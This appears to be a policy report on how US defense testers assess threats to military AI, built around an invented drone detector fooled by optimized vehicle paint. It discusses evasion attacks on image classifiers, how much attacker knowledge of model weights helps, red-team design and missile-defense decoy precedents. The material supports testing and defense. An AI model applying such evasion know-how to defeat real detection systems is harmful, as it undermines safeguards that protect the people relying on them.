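The 2020 instruction requires both developmental and operational testing to focus on the emerging or projected threat, which means the threat at least ten years after the system first becomes operational. If the army expects to field the drone in 2028, the testers should test against the enemy they expect in 2038 or later. This is more demanding than the AcqNotes summary of the VOLT report, which describes comparing the program with likely threats at the time of initial operation.

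Defense analysts have long projected threats years ahead. The U.S. Army (1986) required its analysts to work from approved intelligence products that covered the next five years, the five after that, and the ten after those. The standard starting point was a document on the Soviet army. AcqNotes' *System Threat Assessment* describes later "capstone" assessments that looked 20 years ahead in particular areas of warfare.

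A ten-year projection of attacks on AI can't usefully describe particular paint patterns, because engineers will probably have retrained the drone's detector several times by 2038 and each version may be vulnerable to different paint. The enemy's general ability is easier to project. An analyst can say with some confidence that a competent army in 2038 will be able to recover a drone, read its software and optimize a pattern against it, since researchers have already published the methods. This is arguably easier to forecast than the range of a missile the enemy hasn't designed yet.

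The reactive threat is the enemy capability expected to appear in response to the system itself. The paint is an example, since nobody would develop it if the drone didn't exist. VOLT reports replaced the System Threat Assessment Report (STAR), which AcqNotes' *Intelligence & Security* describes as an assessment of a potential adversary's ability to neutralize or degrade a system under development. An analyst reading this description may think about enemy reactions, but could also satisfy it by listing countermeasures the enemy already had.

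According to AcqNotes, DIA Instruction 5000.002 contained the detailed requirements for the STAR's contents. Its 2018 edition is one of the two DIA documents on the classified network. Neither the 2020 Pentagon instruction nor the 2021 guidebook mentions a reactive threat section, so outsiders can't tell from them whether a VOLT report must include one.

The public rules contain some partial substitutes for a reactive threat assessment, which starts from the new system and considers how an enemy would respond to it. The 2021 guidebook advises programs to consider "predictive and future threats" when they write critical intelligence parameters. In the U.S. Space Force, sponsors of a new requirement should identify emerging technologies that would significantly degrade it if fielded. The Air Force wants threat analysis to emphasize potential adversaries' research. All of these encourage forecasts,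 but they start mainly from what the enemy or technology is doing.

### Attacks that leave nothing to observe

The argument that this process falls back on observed tactics is strongest for attacks that the enemy computes, such as paint patterns designed to fool an AI system. A new missile leaves signs for years before it enters service, including test flights, factories, budgets and sometimes export brochures. But engineers can develop a paint pattern indoors on an ordinary computer, perhaps in weeks. The first visible sign may be a column of painted vehicles on the road, so an analyst who waits for a sighting will be too late for the first use.

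Projection answers part of this objection, as does the Air Force instruction, which has analysts decide on the relevant threats "or classes of threats" to a program. The survivability manual similarly lets testers consider families of threats. The public rules don't prohibit an analyst from stating in a VOLT report that the enemy will be able to design patterns against captured models, and leaving the testers to produce the actual pattern.

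Analysts will probably often leave attacks on AI out of their threat reports for practical reasons. The 2021 guidebook calls the defense intelligence enterprise "task-saturated" and lists demand for intelligence beyond its production capacity as a standing problem. A busy center will find it easier to reuse a module on decoys, which has decades of reporting behind it, than to write a new assessment of machine-learning attacks for one small drone. The sourcing standards don't require that a tactic has been observed, but they make observed tactics safer to include. This is an inference from the incentives, since the finished reports are secret and outsiders can't count how many mention attacks on AI.

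Army rules offer one precedent for openly going beyond the approved threat. Under the 1986 regulation, the Army's intelligence staff could approve a deviation from approved intelligence in an analysis, provided the analysis carried a conspicuous note that it had used a "threat excursion". The 2007 regulation allowed excursions for a narrower purpose. If the enemy in a standard planning scenario was too weak to stress the system under test, planners could add threats from the validated STAR. An excursion of the 1986 kind would suit the paint better, because the intelligence staff could approve it as a plausible attack that no intelligence report described, and readers would know from the note that it came from outside the validated threat.

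### MITRE ATLAS as a threat catalogue

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, publishes a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. It is laid out like MITRE's older ATT&CK catalogue, which sorts the behavior of real hackers into tactics (what they want to achieve at each stage) and techniques (how they do it). MITRE bases ATT&CK on observed intrusions, but for ATLAS it also accepts realistic demonstrations by security researchers and red teams. It labels each ATLAS case study as either an incident or an exercise.

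The incidents include Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users taught to produce abusive posts in 2016. The exercises include one in which researchers got past a commercial malware detector by adding harmless text to malicious files, and another in which a MITRE team used a physical pattern to fool a face identification service. None of these exercises involved an enemy, so a defense analyst who accepted only hostile use as evidence would have had nothing to report about the techniques when the researchers published them.

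ATLAS can't replace a validated threat. An entry shows that a technique worked against some system, but not whether a particular army has the people, captured hardware or motive to use it. It also doesn't set an attack budget. A malware detector on an office computer differs so much from a vehicle detector on a drone that success against one is weak evidence about the other.

The two sources would work well together in a steering group. The testers could take "evasion with a pattern optimized on the model" from ATLAS as a known technique. The intelligence center could then judge whether the enemy could carry it out and what the enemy would have to capture first. This would be less work for the center than discovering the technique, and the VOLT report could cite a published demonstration. The attack would still have to be accredited, which is harder for an attack no enemy has used.

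### Keeping the threat current

Even a good threat assessment goes out of date while engineers build the system. The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Secretary of Defense, found in its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (August 2024) a growing mismatch between the threats used to set a program's requirements and those used in its operational testing, often years later. The board wanted the threat assessed continuously throughout a program. It recommended that the services have their program executive officers, who manage groups of related programs, set up and pay for threat assessment teams. The teams would know the systems under development well and work with DIA and other intelligence agencies.

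This recommendation would help with AI, because a team that knows both the detector and the enemy could notice that a captured drone matters. However, it gives the funding and responsibility to the people who buy the systems, so the teams would be less independent than an intelligence center. Validation by a military service or DIA would still be a useful check on the teams.

The board also separated the parts of a threat that change slowly from those that change quickly. Physical processes limit what an enemy weapon can do, and analysts can often define these limits long before they understand the weapon's sensors or decision logic. The board therefore suggested basing requirements on a physics-based threat, stating only broad capabilities for the parts that change quickly, and updating them as intelligence comes in. If enemy capabilities exceed what the program planned for, officials should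 either formally accept the risk or plan an upgrade.

A crew can repaint a tank overnight, so the pattern on it can change about as fast as any threat can. But paint can reproduce only certain colors, the pattern has to fit on the vehicle, and mud and shadow will cover some of it. An analyst could define the threat as any pattern within those limits without knowing which one the enemy will choose. These patterns make up D, the set of permitted changes used to calculate a robustness score, and this definition would stay valid for years even as the enemy switched patterns.

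The group closest to this work is the Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA), which the operational test office and DIA set up jointly in 2000. Its analysts, engineers and modelers connect the intelligence agencies to operational and live fire testing. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)*, which covers fiscal year 2025, reports 130 intelligence analysis projects and more than 75 cyber threat briefings for the operational test office's staff. TETRA also helped with 14 efforts to validate threat surrogates and models, and it maintains a database of more than 2,000 threat representations, targets, simulations and pieces of foreign equipment.

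TETRA's work on AI was mostly about enemies who use AI. It researched 38 projects on AI-enabled electronic warfare, in which jammers or radars use machine learning to adjust their behavior, and produced 19 reports. Some of this work supported adaptive test environments and models of enemy jammers that learn. The experience is valuable for simulating an opponent who changes during a test, although it concerns radio signals and the opponent doesn't necessarily know the American system's design.

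TETRA also reviewed the VOLT report for one program under oversight, partly to address vulnerabilities that AI and machine learning introduce. The review is direct public evidence that a validated threat document can cover weaknesses in the system's own AI. The public account doesn't name the program or the attacks, and it describes the review as part of an effort against cyber threats, so it is unclear whether the revised report covers evasion.

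For cyber tests, however, the unit says it bases its support on "real-world active threats", with test conditions that mirror adversaries' tactics. Observed tactics are a sound basis for these tests because hackers attack American networks every day and leave records of their methods. Few armies have yet had the chance to attack an American vehicle detector, so the same method would give testers far fewer tactics to work from.

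One test that TETRA coordinated came closer to the drone's problem. The Army was preparing to test an autonomous transport vehicle that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The department's Center for Countermeasures found a way to emulate an enemy who uses lasers to degrade that sensor. Like the paint, this attack targets what the vehicle senses, but the enemy needs to know only that the vehicle carries lidar.

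## How earlier weapons tests treated adversaries who react

Long before any weapon contained a trained model, testers had to deal with enemies who could design countermeasures to a particular weapon. The best-documented American case is missile defense. In 1999 and 2000, intelligence analysts, outside physicists, the head of the program and the operational test office all wrote about the problem and disagreed about how capable an enemy the tests should assume.

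### Decoys in missile defense tests

The planned National Missile Defense system would launch an interceptor from the ground at an incoming warhead. The interceptor would release a kill vehicle, a small craft that would use infrared sensors to home in on the warhead and destroy it by ramming it in space. In *Statement of Lieutenant General Ronald T. Kadish, USAF*, Kadish (2000), then head of the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization (now the Missile Defense Agency), told Congress that the goal was to defend all fifty states against a limited attack with "unsophisticated countermeasures" by countries such as North Korea, Iran and Iraq. A countermeasure is anything the attacker adds to the missile to confuse or overwhelm the defense.

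Space has no air to slow light objects, so a balloon and a warhead released together stay on nearly the same path. The defense therefore has to tell them apart by how they look to its sensors, a task engineers call discrimination. Like the drone's vehicle detector, the defense has to recognize its target among things the enemy chose to put there.

In its estimate of the missile threat over the following 15 years, the National Intelligence Council (1999) noted that rivals had historically developed countermeasures in reaction to missile defenses or in anticipation of them. It expected countries other than Russia and China to do the same. It listed technology that these countries could readily get, including simple balloon decoys, radar-absorbing material and chaff (clouds of metal strips that clutter a radar picture), and thought they could have countermeasures ready by the time they flight-tested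 their missiles.

This was a projection, since there was little or no direct evidence of countermeasure programs in these countries. The analysts also admitted that they could miss much larger developments, as they hadn't known that North Korea's Taepo Dong-1 rocket had a third stage until its launch in August 1998. Some of them also worried about overestimating the threat, and thought that the prominence given to missiles that countries "could" develop made implausible ones look too credible.

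The program's engineers designed the system around 13 scenarios, all of which involved only unsophisticated countermeasures. Four were launches by states such as North Korea. The other nine were accidental or unauthorized launches by the major nuclear powers, although Russia and China had numerous countermeasures according to the intelligence estimate. The operational test office reviewed the program in August 2000, but the Pentagon withheld the review from the public until June 2001. The Arms Control Association's *August 2000 Pentagon Report on NMD Technology* (2001) contains long excerpts.

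The main contract had the same limit. It required a first version that worked against "unsophisticated" countermeasures, which it defined narrowly. The test office pointed out that the definition excluded tumbling warheads and non-spherical balloons, although both seemed simple to produce. The test program therefore left out some easy countermeasures because of the contract's wording, regardless of whether an enemy might use them.

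The flight tests became simpler before they became harder. In the first two, which only checked what the sensors could detect, the target missile released a mock warhead and nine decoys. The next three tried to hit the warhead, and Kadish's organization cut the decoys from nine to one large balloon. Only the first of these attempts, in October 1999, succeeded. In January 2000 a cooling fault disabled the kill vehicle's infrared sensors in the last seconds, and in July the kill vehicle failed to separate from its booster. Kadish defended the simple targets, saying these tests were about hitting a warhead at very high speed, and promised harder ones. The test office agreed that the kill vehicle had picked out the warhead in October 1999, but called this a modest achievement because the balloon looked very different from the warhead.

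### What the critics said an enemy could do

*Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000), published that April, was the main outside criticism. The group, all physicists and engineers, worked with the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Security Studies Program at MIT and used only open literature. They argued that a potential attacker could also work from open literature, since the government had published a great deal about the system and its sensors.

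A group of analysts studying the proposed US missile defense couldn't observe enemy decoys, so they reasoned from what a country would be able to build. The Nautilus Institute's *Countermeasures to the Proposed US National Missile Defense System*, by a member of the group, explains that a country can develop a countermeasure without anyone noticing, so analysts have to judge its capability from its general technical level. The group assumed that a country able to build a long-range missile would be about as good at building countermeasures. Like an attack budget, this assumption rules out an all-powerful enemy without requiring anyone to have seen the attack.

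The attacker also has the advantage of moving second. The defense has to commit to its sensors and interceptors years in advance, and the attacker can then tailor the countermeasure to them. The paint in the invented drone case and every other reactive threat depend on this sequence.

The cleverest countermeasure was what the group called anti-simulation. A cheap decoy that looks exactly like a warhead is difficult to build, so the attacker disguises the warhead as a decoy. The warhead goes inside a balloon of aluminized plastic, and the missile releases it along with many similar empty balloons. Suppose four missiles each release 50 balloons, with one warhead per missile. The defense faces 200 balloons with the 100 interceptors that Kadish's organization planned to base in Alaska. Even if every interceptor hits a different balloon, half of the balloons get through, and the chance that the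 defense has destroyed all four warheads is about 6 percent.

The group also proposed a shroud, cooled with liquid nitrogen, that would cut the warhead's infrared radiation by a factor of at least one million. The signal from a small source weakens with the square of the distance, so the same sensor would have to be about a thousand times closer to detect the warhead, leaving the kill vehicle no time to steer.

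Kadish replied to the report in his statement to Congress in September 2000, and took up each of its three main countermeasures.

| Countermeasure | How it would work, according to Sessler and colleagues | Kadish's objection | What the dispute depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hundred or more small bombs carrying a chemical or biological agent | The missile releases them soon after its engines stop, and there are too many to intercept | Heat shields and fuses leave little room for the agent, and chemical bombs released early would land too far apart to be lethal | How much agent reaches each area on the ground |
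| Warhead hidden in one of many balloons | All the balloons look the same to every sensor | The balloons must keep matching for the whole flight, which is hard to engineer | Whether the warhead visibly changes its balloon's temperature or motion |
| Cooled shroud | The kill vehicle sees the warhead too late to hit it | Radars and optical sensors still see the warhead and send its position until moments before impact | Whether that position is accurate enough for the final approach |

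Kadish also argued that, to trust a countermeasure, an attacker would need access to the American technology and an understanding of how the defense operates. He said most countries had no test range, and a country that tested its decoys in flight would reveal their characteristics to American sensors. Britain had spent more than ten years and about $2 billion adding countermeasures to its submarine missiles, and had to use American ranges to test them.

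This is a strong reply to the claim that simple countermeasures are also easy to get right, but it is weaker against a country that can accept a good deal of doubt about whether its weapons will work. The National Intelligence Council's analysts thought that new missile powers might flight-test a missile only once and would value it mainly as a threat, so it wouldn't have to be very reliable. Such a country might also put untested balloons on its missiles, and the defense would still have to deal with them if they worked. Kadish added that the panel had claimed to know more about the system's final version than he did, because nobody had finished planning it.

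### What the test office asked for

The operational test office did not fully agree with either side. It stressed that the system was at an early stage and that it expected its assessment to change. But it wanted the program to stop using the large balloon, which didn't resemble the warhead at all, and to fly decoys designed to copy the warhead's signature.

The office was equally concerned about what the defenders knew beforehand. In the tests so far, they had rehearsed the engagement knowing which objects would appear, what path they would take and when the launch would happen. The office wanted operational tests to stop this practice. It also asked for a "pop quiz" flight, in which the radar would face several decoys without unrealistically detailed information about them beforehand. Sessler and colleagues had made the same complaint about earlier American tests with decoys, writing that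 the defense had picked out the mock warhead only because it knew in advance how the objects would differ.

The most useful idea in the review involved the Countermeasures Hands-On Program, a small red team in Kadish's organization that built countermeasures a country like North Korea might be able to build. The team had very little funding, and its charter kept it from attempting sophisticated designs, but the test office considered its work realistic and challenging and wanted it included in flight and ground tests. The office also wanted the Defense Intelligence Agency to follow the team's experiments, investigate how far potential enemies could use the same technology, and report back to help the team plan its next designs.

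This arrangement makes up for the lack of sightings. Engineers find out what works by building it, and intelligence analysts then judge who else could build it, a question they know how to answer. Sessler and colleagues objected, however, that the missile defense organization controlled the red teams' funding, so the people whose job was to defeat the system depended on the people who wanted it to succeed. They called for an independent red team whose countermeasures the defense would not know in advance, and for an independent panel to review the program's threat document, which they believed underestimated the enemy.

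Kadish and Philip Coyle, the director of the operational test office, appeared before the House Committee on Government Reform (2000) on September 8. A week earlier, President Clinton had declined to authorize deployment of the system, saying he did not have enough confidence in its technology or operational effectiveness.

The United States later fielded the interceptors anyway. In 2000 the program had planned for its ninth flight test, late in fiscal year 2002, to introduce balloons that matched parts of the warhead's signature. But according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (2019), no test through 2018 included realistic decoys or other countermeasures to be expected in a real attack.

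In 2022, the American Physical Society, a membership organization for physicists, examined a hypothetical North Korean attack. It found existing defenses inadequate even against a small number of relatively unsophisticated missiles, a conclusion the Missile Defense Agency disputed (Breaking Defense, *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats*, 2022). A panel of the society returned to the subject in *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025). According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*, the panel concluded that the interceptors cannot be expected within 15 years to protect reliably against more than the simplest attacks, because they are vulnerable to countermeasures. Science News' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' plan has a major obstacle* reports that the panel considered defense against even a small attack uncertain.

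These critics are less independent of one another than their different publishers suggest. Steve Fetter worked on both the 2000 and the 2025 study, Laura Grego was affiliated with the Union of Concerned Scientists when she co-chaired the 2025 study, and Coyle joined her study group after leaving the government. Their calculations may still be right. A flight test against decoys designed by outsiders would be better evidence for either side.

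### Red teams in cyber tests

In cyber testing, a red team (government hackers playing the enemy) usually attacks the software and networks that the unit will actually use. Intelligence only has to describe the kind of attacker, including its skill and tools. The team finds the specific weakness itself, and it doesn't need a report of an earlier break-in to start looking.

The operational test office (DOT&E) developed the rules for this over several years. Its *Clarification of Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Information Assurance* (2010) required the test master plan to specify what the red team needed for its penetration test and which threat it would emulate. If the system shared a network with more critical or more secret systems, the office expected testers to plan for the threat appropriate to those systems. Testers might therefore emulate a strong enemy because of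 what it could reach through the system, even if nobody had reported such an enemy attacking the system itself.

DOT&E's *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2014) replaced an older six-step process with two phases, a cooperative test and then an adversarial one. The procedures covered weapons as well as office computer systems, and DOT&E would use the results to judge whether a system was effective and survivable. A security certification didn't exempt a program from the tests, because DOT&E treated the two as separate requirements. In 2018 DOT&E issued new procedures under the same title, which made cybersecurity part of all operational testing.

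Congress also directed the office to assess live military networks during training exercises. In those assessments, red teams attack networks with real users and administrators, many of them busy with other work. Reporting on the fiscal year 2016 assessments, DOT&E said the department had paid more attention to cybersecurity over the previous seven years and had added resources and expertise. The office put further details in a classified report that July. Outsiders can therefore see that the testing grew, but they know much less about how often the red teams got in and how they did it.

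The office was more open about one way its red teams fell short of a real attacker. In August 2016 it wrote to the test agencies and the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs large shared computing centers for the department. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity Testing of Systems Hosted in Defense Information Systems Agency* (2016) criticizes the test plans the office received for often putting unrealistic restrictions on red teams attacking systems hosted in those centers. The restrictions may arise because a program manager can authorize attacks on the program's own software, but the servers it runs on belong to someone else and carry other people's work. A hostile state would have no reason to respect that boundary, and might prefer to go in through the servers.

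If a red team breaks in despite restrictions like these, an unrestricted enemy could too. If the team fails, the defenders may have done well, or the test plan may have ruled out the easiest route in. A report of a failed break-in therefore has to state the restrictions.

Red teams also differ from states in the tools and methods they use. A red team using TETRA's material on active attackers can find an unknown hole in a new system, but it will probably look for it with familiar methods. A state could spend a year developing a tool for one important target and keep it secret until it was needed. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity Operational Test and Evaluation Priorities and Improvements* (2016) opens with the point that new threats and defenses keep appearing.

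### Space systems

For many years, operational tests of satellites and their ground stations usually left out the enemy. The operational test office (DOT&E) attributes this to real and assumed limitations, above all the widespread belief that space systems would operate in a peaceful environment. In March 2016 it issued guidance on threats in space system tests. The later version in its handbook for test master plans calls that belief "no longer valid" because potential adversaries are pursuing weapons against space systems. DOT&E lists cyberattacks, electronic warfare, directed energy (such as lasers) and physical attack among the threats testers should represent.

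Under the guidance, the fact that a satellite wasn't designed to withstand a threat also doesn't justify leaving that threat out of the test. For example, if a satellite has no protection against jamming of its control link, its operators still need to know how soon they would notice the jamming, what they could do about it, and how much of the mission would survive, even if everyone involved can guess how the test will end.

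An equivalent rule for AI would be valuable. Under the space guidance's reasoning, testers would not be justified in leaving optimized paint out of the tests just because nobody asked the drone's developers for a detector that resists it.

DOT&E also sets an order of preference for representing a threat. Testers should use the actual enemy system if they can. If they can't get it, or if using it would be too dangerous or against policy, they should use an accredited surrogate or, failing that, an accredited simulation. The last resort is a white card, an event that the referees declare without anyone carrying it out. For example, the referees might tell the platoon that the drone's software had missed three tanks. The test would then show how the platoon reacts, but not whether paint can hide a tank.

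The office would also prefer that an opposing commander direct the threats as parts of one plan while the operators adjust their tactics to defend the mission. This is closer to an enemy who reacts than a fixed list of attacks would be. A commander who sees the operators switch to a backup link can have it jammed too, if the test plan allows it.

The guidance doesn't let a program exclude a threat because of the system's design, but like the survivability manual, it limits testers to validated threats. It sets rules for tests but reports no results, so it's evidence of what the office wants, not of what satellite testers have since done.

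### Jammers built for a particular radar

Electronic warfare engineers have long designed attacks around a particular sensor. A radar sends out a pulse and works out the distance to an aircraft from the time the echo takes to return. A jammer on the aircraft can record the pulse and send back a copy slightly late, and each extra microsecond makes the aircraft seem 150 meters farther away. To make the false echo convincing, the jammer's designers need to know the radar's signals and how its receiver chooses between competing echoes, so a technique that works well against one radar may do nothing to another. They may learn these details from a captured radar or by recording its signals over a long period.

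Electronic warfare closely resembles the example of the painted vehicle. But armed forces keep most details of their radars and jammers secret, so it is more useful as an analogy than as a public record of how testers handled the problem.

The operational test office acknowledges that its equipment is behind. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls for significant and sustained investment in test facilities, partly to emulate enemy systems that use new technology in the electromagnetic spectrum, software and AI. The office also wants to close gaps that prevent testers from confirming that weapons can withstand emerging threats. Testers who can't reproduce an advanced enemy jammer can't find out how well a radar would work against it, even if an intelligence report describes the jammer clearly.

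### What moved each program, and how close each case is to AI

In missile defense, outside critics and the operational test office pressed for tests against adversaries who react, but the test program responded slowly, and neither could change the contract's definition of an unsophisticated countermeasure. Cyber testing changed faster because the operational test office approved the test plans and Congress had separately ordered assessments. Red teams could also attack the existing system without waiting for anyone to build an imitation enemy missile. In space, officials changed the policy before any enemy had attacked an American satellite, because they believed that potential adversaries were building weapons.

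Missile defense most resembles AI in the argument it provoked over how far analysts may reason from what the enemy could build. But the two differ on the point Kadish relied on most. He doubted that an attacker could trust an untested decoy, and testing one would require a range and reveal the decoy. The engineers who copied the drone's model can test their paint in private for a tiny fraction of $2 billion, and the final outdoor check takes only a field and a camera.

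Physicists in the missile dispute could also calculate a balloon's temperature from its coating and the sunlight falling on it, and both sides accepted the physics even when they disagreed about the engineering. Nobody can similarly calculate which paint will fool a trained detector, so testers have to search for it.

Cyber testing comes closest in method, because the red team works on the actual target and changes its approach as it learns. Programmers can often fix the specific hole it finds, though, whereas a detector retrained to recognize one pattern may still fail against another. If testers asked a red team to defeat the drone's detector, a plan that withheld the model's weights could be as restrictive as the plans the operational test office complained about in 2016.

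The Countermeasures Hands-On Program would be the easiest of these precedents to copy for AI. A small team of engineers with a copy of the detector, ordinary paint and a fixed amount of time would cost very little by the standards of missile defense. If the drone's program office paid for the team, the same funding problem would arise, because the office would be paying for evidence that its own drone doesn't work.

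## Deciding what the simulated adversary knows about the AI system

Before engineers could paint a vehicle to defeat the drone in a test, someone would have to decide what they may know about its detector and what they may do on the range. Writing "white-box evasion attack" in the test plan would not settle this, because two teams with the complete model could still have very different resources, such as an afternoon and a roll of tape or three months and a paint shop.

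### Writing the adversary down

A usable description of the adversary has nine entries and a note on the evidence behind them. Five entries cover what the adversary knows, and they are listed separately because an enemy would get each kind of knowledge in a different way. Published research gives a fair idea of the architecture, meaning the type, number and arrangement of the model's layers. To get the weights, an enemy needs a copy of the model. The training pictures are probably on the developer's servers, so getting them would take a break-in or an insider. An enemy can learn which sensors a drone carries from a crashed one or a sales brochure, and can learn the unit's tactics, such as its usual flying height, by watching its drones fly.

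The entry for queries gives the number of inputs the adversary may submit and what the model returns, since a label alone helps an attacker less than a label with a confidence score. The number is easy to get wrong. Several research papers reported that attackers without inside knowledge could fool image classifiers more than 95 percent of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (2025) reports that direct attacks on commercial cloud services worked less well and attributes the difference to common mistakes in the earlier papers. A planner who copies "1,000 queries" into a test plan may therefore create a weaker adversary than intended.

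Control of the scene covers the physical changes the adversary may make. Academic studies usually limit the total change to a picture so that a person would hardly notice it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) points to earlier work showing that real attackers may have more freedom. An enemy crew could cover a hull in bright stripes, but a soldier watching the drone's video might notice them, so the entry has to state whether the change must fool the soldier as well as the software. It should also list what the enemy can't control, such as the weather and the drone's path.

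A planner should also list the adversary's time and computing, in actual quantities. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the research organization RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) needed about a minute of computing to alter each second of a sound recording so that software misinterpreted it. That amount of computing wouldn't hold back any army. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), letting the attack try more changes at each step, which takes more computing, made it stronger, but with diminishing returns beyond a certain point.

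The enemy's goal is the entry planners could most easily forget. An enemy can try to hide real vehicles from the drone, or try to make it report vehicles that aren't there until the platoon stops trusting it. Zhang and colleagues studied only hiding and left decoys for future work, so their reassuring findings don't apply to an enemy who wants to cause false alarms.

Here is the form for three adversaries in the invented drone case, with made-up quantities:

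| Entry | Net-and-decoy adversary | Substitute-model adversary | Captured-model adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Unknown | A guess from published vehicle detectors | Exact |
| Weights | Unknown | Unknown | Exact copy of the fielded version |
| Training data | None | 5,000 pictures of its own vehicles | The developer's pictures, plus 5,000 of its own vehicles |
| Sensors | Knows that the drone has a daylight camera | Camera type and resolution | Camera type, resolution and all image processing |
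| Tactics | Usual flying height and hours | Usual flying height and hours | The platoon's written procedures |
| Queries | None | None to the drone's model, unlimited to the substitute | Unlimited to the copy |
| Control of the scene | Nets and inflatable decoys | Paint on ten vehicles, with no control of ground, light or the drone's path | Paint on ten vehicles, with no control of ground, light or the drone's path |
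| Time and computing | Two days for the crews, no computing | Two engineers, four weeks, one workstation | Two engineers, four weeks, one workstation |
| Goal | The drone misses vehicles or marks decoys | The drone misses painted vehicles on most passes | The drone misses painted vehicles on most passes |
| Evidence | Intelligence reports of current practice | Published research and an estimate of enemy skill | An assumption that the enemy recovers an intact drone |

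The planner gives the adversaries with paint the same paint, time and goal so that any difference in how well their patterns hide vehicles comes from knowledge. If the pattern made with the captured model hides vehicles much better than the pattern made with the substitute, the army learns roughly how much losing a drone would help an adversary. If the captured-model adversary also had an extra month, nobody could separate the effect of the month from the effect of the model.

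On the form, the captured-model adversary has the training pictures, even though they wouldn't be on the drone. They are included because the program can supply them and the third column is supposed to describe full knowledge. A planner who wanted to simulate only the adversary in the original scenario would leave out the pictures.

### The cyber rule on initial access

Cyber testers already have to do part of this. Under the Department of Defense's survivability manual, each cyber test plan must describe the attacker's initial access, meaning what the attacker can reach when the test starts. The manual distinguishes physical access to the equipment from logical access, which is the ability to use the software, for example through a login. (It also calls this "virtual" access, apparently meaning the same thing.) It lists three conditions:

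- The attacker has neither kind of access, like a hacker abroad with no account on the system.
- The attacker has both, like a maintenance worker with a password.
- The attacker has virtual access only, like someone who has stolen a password and logs in from far away.

The test team has to try every condition that applies to the system, so a planner needs a reason to leave out the insider. No comparable rule exists for attacks on AI, so a planner doesn't have to consider a captured model.

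Giving the red team a starting position also makes good use of a short test. A team with two weeks might spend all of them trying to get past outer defenses that an enemy with two years might well breach, and nobody would learn how well the inner defenses work. Starting some tests inside lets the testers study what an intruder could do without first proving that an intrusion is possible.

The list omits an attacker who can touch the equipment but has no login, such as a soldier who finds a crashed drone. Classifying attackers by their access at the start of the test also fits AI badly. When the painted tank drives onto the road, its crew can't touch the drone overhead or log in to it, so by the cyber labels they are the weakest attackers on the list. Their advantage comes from another drone of the same type, which their engineers took apart months earlier. A rule for AI has to cover what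 the attacker learned before the attack as well as what the attacker can reach during it.

A rule for AI in the same style could read:

Testers should describe what the attacker knows about the model in each test. They should test three conditions, leaving out any that do not apply to the system: the attacker knows only what an outsider can observe, has built a substitute model from public research and its own data, or has an exact copy of the fielded model. For each condition, they should state the attacker's queries, physical changes, time, computing power and goal.

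Program offices would probably argue about the words "unless they do not apply". An office that keeps its model on a guarded server could claim that nobody will ever copy it, but that prediction could be wrong. The drone's program office could not make that claim, because every drone carries the model's weights over enemy territory.

Planners can record these entries without a new rule, because the existing manual already requires a test plan to list the attack conditions and operational objectives for each planned attack technique, and the entries in the form would fit there. In *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, similarly recommended that the Air Force add attacks on the AI component's availability, integrity and confidentiality to traditional cybersecurity testing.

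### The case for assuming full knowledge

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about the system except the key, which users can change whenever they like. Cryptographers adopted the principle because armies lose equipment and clerks change sides, and a cipher that relies on a secret design fails for all its users once someone discovers the design.

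A vehicle detector that works only while its design stays secret has the same weakness as a cipher that depends on a secret design. The detector's weights are the nearest thing it has to a key, but the army can't change them as easily as a cipher clerk changes a key. It would have to train a new model and load it onto every drone. The new model may not even be much safer, because attacks built against the old one may also work on it.

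Zhang and colleagues measured how much each kind of knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny pictures in ten categories such as cars, dogs and ships. The classifier labeled 73 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. They attacked it five times. When the attacker lacked the weights, they developed the attack on a stand-in model and transferred it to the classifier.

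| What the attacker had | Correct labels under attack |
|---|---|
| Neither the architecture nor the training data | 18% |
| Training data, but a wrong guess at the architecture | 16% |
| Architecture, but only its own training data | 15% |
| Architecture and training data | 10% |
| Architecture, training data and weights | 8% |

Random guessing among ten equally common categories would be right 10 percent of the time. So complete secrecy improved the classifier from slightly worse than guessing to slightly better, which would still be too inaccurate for a platoon to use.

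The researchers warned that results would vary from case to case, and suggested that their outsider did so well because both sides' pictures came from the same uniform collection. When they blurred the attacker's pictures to imitate a different sensor, the classifier's score under attack rose only from 18 to 20 percent. A real enemy's photographs would probably differ from the developer's in more ways than sharpness.

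In another experiment, the defender tried something close to changing the key. It trained three models, each on a third of the pictures, then put one into use and kept the others in reserve in case the attacker stole it. Against an attacker with no inside knowledge, each model classified 10 to 12 percent of pictures correctly, compared with 18 percent for a single model trained on all the pictures. Here, the harm from preparing for a theft outweighed the benefit of secrecy.

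Another defense scrambled each picture before the classifier saw it, in a way the attacker would find hard to copy. This made the attacks much less effective but reduced the classifier's accuracy by 20 percent. It would also fail if the attacker captured a drone, since the drone's computer has to contain the scrambling instructions.

Secrets about a weapon also tend to leak over a long service life, through lost equipment, hackers, insiders and contractors.

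An argument from mathematics also favors full knowledge. Take the set D of changes that the adversary may make. An attacker who knows the whole model can in principle find the worst change in D for any picture. An attacker who knows less but has the same D can't do better than the worst, so the detector's score against the informed attacker is a lower bound on its score against everyone else:

accuracy(full knowledge, D) ≤ accuracy(partial knowledge, D)

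If the drone still finds most vehicles when the adversary has captured its model, the testers don't need to argue about how much a less informed enemy might know.

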